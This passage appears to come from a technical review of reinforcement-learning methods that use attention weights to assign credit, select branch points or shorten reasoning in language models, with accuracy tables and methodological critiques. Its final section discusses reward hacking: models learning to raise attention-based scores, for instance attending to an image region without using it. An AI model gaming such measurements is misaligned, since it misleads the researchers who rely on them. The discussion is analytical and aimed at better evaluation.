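The larger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, has many secondary attention sinks, so some of its high-FCI steps may score high only because they contain one. AttnRL still improved this model. Perhaps the sinks rarely affect which steps AttnRL selects, or the exact choice of step matters little.

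### Giving high-FAI tokens more credit

Li and colleagues keep GRPO's answers as they are and change how much each token counts. In answers with a nonnegative advantage, they multiply the advantage by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI. In the example with two right answers out of eight, those tokens would get an advantage of 2.60 instead of 1.73. Wrong answers keep their usual advantages.

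They also tested two alternatives. One gives the extra credit to tokens at the start of a phrase, where attention shifts from distant tokens to nearby ones. This method doesn't use the attention a token receives. The other, coupled credit, starts with high-FAI tokens, but if the preceding words make such a token predictable, it moves part of that token's extra credit back to the token that introduced the phrase.

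The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, and Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6% | 39.4% |
| Random | 55.0% | 39.6% |
| High entropy | 57.7% | 40.1% |
| High FAI | 60.4% | 42.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.9% | 41.3% |
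| Coupled | 63.1% | 43.2% |

The random control matters because multiplying some advantages by 1.5 also makes the training updates larger. On Countdown, extra credit for random tokens accounts for 2.4 of the 7.8 points gained with FAI. FAI's lead over high-entropy tokens is only 2.7 points, and with 512 test puzzles, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points if the two sets of results were independent. On a set of general questions, FAI's gain was smaller, from 48.0% to 49.6%, while random and high-entropy credit made almost no difference.

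The strongest evidence for FAI comes from reversing the rule. Giving the extra credit to the 40% of tokens with the lowest FAI reduced the mathematics average to 33.1%, well below plain GRPO. Giving it to random tokens had almost no effect on mathematics, so FAI must separate tokens in a way that matters for training. But it could be separating them by type, for example by giving function words low scores, rather than by their effect on later reasoning.

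Signals other than received attention can also be useful. Giving extra credit at the start of phrases worked nearly as well as FAI on Countdown, and slightly better in mathematics for the 4-billion-parameter model (38.6% versus 38.2% with short answers). The benefit may come mainly from emphasizing the points where the model selects its next phrase.

Other results suggest caution about the exact figures. Coupled credit averaged 43.2% when it covered the top 40% of tokens, but only 40.6% with the top 20% and 40.2% with the top 60%. This narrow peak could be partly noise, and the tables give no error bars. The published training curves also show a running average of peak performance, which cannot fall, so they hide any later decline.

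### Less reinforcement for redundant steps

Other methods use attention to shorten reasoning. A simple length penalty rewards short correct answers more than long ones, but it treats necessary and unnecessary steps in the same answer alike. *AttnPO* adjusts this penalty for each step, using the attention weights from the final solution to that step in three selected heads.

A step counts as redundant if its score is below this threshold:

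threshold = p² × (tokens in the final solution / tokens in the whole response)

The fraction is roughly the score that a step would get if the solution spread its attention evenly, and p is the share of attempts at the problem that succeeded. For a 400-token solution in a 4,000-token response, the threshold is 0.1 if the model always solves the problem and 0.025 if it succeeds half the time. The threshold is lower on harder problems, so fewer steps count as redundant.

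The adjustment applies only to correct responses. If the response has a positive advantage, usually because it is short, its redundant steps get less reinforcement. If the advantage is negative because the response is long, the steps above the threshold are exempt from the penalty, while the others still receive it. *AttnPO* thus never turns a reward into a penalty for a low-attention step.

The paper describes delaying the first of these adjustments on hard problems, but the printed condition delays it longer on easy ones. The adjustment starts once the completed share of training exceeds p. It would start a quarter of the way through training for a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, and would never start for one that the model always solves.

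The table compares *AttnPO* with the same length penalty without the attention adjustment, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Before this training | 54.5% | 8,005 |
| | Length penalty | 62.2% | 4,046 |
| | *AttnPO* | 61.8% | 3,114 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Before this training | 70.2% | 6,561 |
| | Length penalty | 73.7% | 4,233 |
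| | *AttnPO* | 73.1% | 2,922 |

The length penalty produces all of the accuracy gain and most of the shortening. The attention adjustment cuts the remaining length by 23% in the smaller model and 31% in the larger one, and lowers accuracy by about half a point. In the smaller model, reinforcing redundant steps less produces nearly all of this extra shortening but lowers accuracy to 60.5%. Exempting essential steps from penalties brings it back to 61.8%.

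*AttnPO* doesn't report how well the same adjustment works on randomly chosen steps, which would be a useful comparison. Raising the length penalty is not an obvious substitute for the adjustment. The researchers found that doubling the penalty's strength in the larger model made answers too short and severely reduced accuracy, even without the attention adjustment.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the scores more directly. The researchers took successful traces on AIME 2024 problems, deleted either the 30% of steps with the highest scores or the 30% with the lowest, and had the model write a final solution from the remaining steps. Deleting high-scoring steps reduced the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, while deleting low-scoring steps had little effect. This is good evidence that the score identifies steps the model needs to write its solution, but it is not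 good evidence that those steps shaped the earlier reasoning.

### Proposing cuts and checking them

*ThoughtFold* uses attention to propose cuts, then checks whether the model can still reach the right answer. It first shortens a correct trace from the end, using binary search to find the shortest opening part that still leads to the right answer. Then it removes steps from the middle, starting with those that receive the least attention from the answer, and again uses binary search to find how many it can remove.

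Each attempt becomes a training example. If the shortened trace works, the model learns to prefer it to the longer one. The training signal encourages only the first step after a cut, so that the model learns to go straight there, and discourages only the steps that the cut removed. If the shortened trace fails, the model learns not to make that jump.

Across five benchmarks, this training reduced the average output of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 10,234 to 4,496 tokens and raised accuracy from 64.6% to 67.4%. In the three other models tested, it cut output by 39% to 43% and raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

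| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 77.1% | 9,932 |
| Shortening from the end only | 78.7% | 6,628 |
| Removing middle steps at random | 77.9% | 6,511 |
| By first-layer attention | 78.7% | 5,899 |
| By middle-layer attention | 79.0% | 5,874 |
| By last-layer attention | 78.9% | 5,911 |

Shortening the chain of thought from the end achieves about four fifths of the total reduction without using attention. Using attention is clearly better than chance for choosing which middle steps to remove. It saves another 754 tokens, while removing middle steps at random saves only 117 and lowers accuracy.

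The choice of layer hardly matters, which *ThoughtFold* treats as a sign that the method is robust. But the method may work simply because the words and numbers a step shares with the answer are enough to identify most of the removable steps. First-layer attention is almost as good as attention from the middle of the network, even though a token's vector in the first layer contains no information from other tokens yet. The match between two tokens in that layer therefore depends only on which tokens they are and how far apart they are. A text search for shared words and numbers would be a useful baseline.

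### Changing the attention instead of reading it

*FROST* (2026) changes the attention calculation itself by replacing softmax with a variant called Softmax1, which adds 1 to the denominator. If a token's scores for three tokens are −2, −3 and −4, all poor matches, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while Softmax1 gives 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. A head can therefore attend to almost nothing, which reduces the surplus attention that would otherwise go to a sink.

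The aim is to remove outliers, the extreme values that *FROST* associates with inefficient reasoning. After training with Softmax1, the largest activations in the model's internal vectors were smaller, and the kurtosis of those vectors was lower. Bogdan and colleagues also use kurtosis, but they calculate it from a head's attention to sentences to find receiver heads. Average sentence entropy rose, which *FROST* interprets as a stronger focus on critical parts of the reasoning. That interpretation is indirect because entropy measures uncertainty, and a sentence can be uncertain without being important.

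*FROST* also compared Softmax1 with two functions that set small weights to exactly zero. It concluded that sharpening attention too much can remove useful reasoning signals along with the outliers. This matters for any method that discards low-attention steps without checking the result.

*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) learns a mask instead of relying on the raw attention weights. Like the causal mask, it adds a number to each attention score before softmax, but training adjusts these numbers to find the tokens in a trace that are crucial for a correct answer. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A mask that subtracts 2 from the first score changes the weights to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. If the correct answer then becomes much less likely, the first token was important for that answer.

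Höth and colleagues turn this measure into a reward for reasoning that affects the final prediction. The reward is meant to discourage a model from writing a plausible trace that has little to do with its answer, while the other methods try to make reasoning more accurate or shorter. The mask is closer to attention suppression than to FCI because it depends on what happens when the attention changes. It also requires additional optimization, whereas FCI only requires reading the weights.

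### Training could change what attention indicates

If training rewards a measurement, the model may learn to improve the measurement without improving what it stands for. AttnRL uses FCI to choose branch points but rewards only correct answers, so a model gains nothing directly by raising a step's FCI. Li and colleagues don't pass gradients through their attention scores, so training can't directly adjust the attention weights to earn more credit. It could still affect them indirectly, because it reinforces the kinds of tokens that tend to score high in successful answers.

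Methods that reward attention itself are more exposed to gaming. In Saliency-R1, a model answers questions about images, and part of its reward depends on how much of an attention-based map falls inside the relevant region. According to *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026), the map combines attention from the answer to the reasoning with attention from the reasoning to the image. The map also accounts for the value vectors, so raising the weight on a near-zero vector would add little to it. However, the model could still learn to attend to the right region without using the information there.

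*Faithful-MR1* (2026) addresses this problem by hiding the visual evidence and finding the response tokens whose predictions change. It then rewards correct answers in which those tokens attend to the image more than other tokens do. The reward is still for attention, but a causal test selects the tokens that should attend to the image.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can change attention too. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) compared models before and after such training and found that attention from reasoning tokens to the image consistently increased in the middle and late layers but changed little in the early ones. The models' gains on finer-grained tests of ability were inconsistent, so more attention to the image did not reliably come with better performance.

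*AttnPO* provides the best evidence of stability, since the heads it selected remained good choices after further training. But that training used only the length penalty, not the attention adjustment, so the result doesn't show that the heads remain informative when the training signal depends on them.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report repeating their tests of FCI or FAI on the trained models. Hiding high-scoring steps before and after training, in traces of similar length, would show whether the scores still indicate the same thing. This test matters most for *FROST*, because under Softmax1 a token's weights no longer sum to 1, so FCI could fall throughout a trace even if every step influenced the others as much as before.
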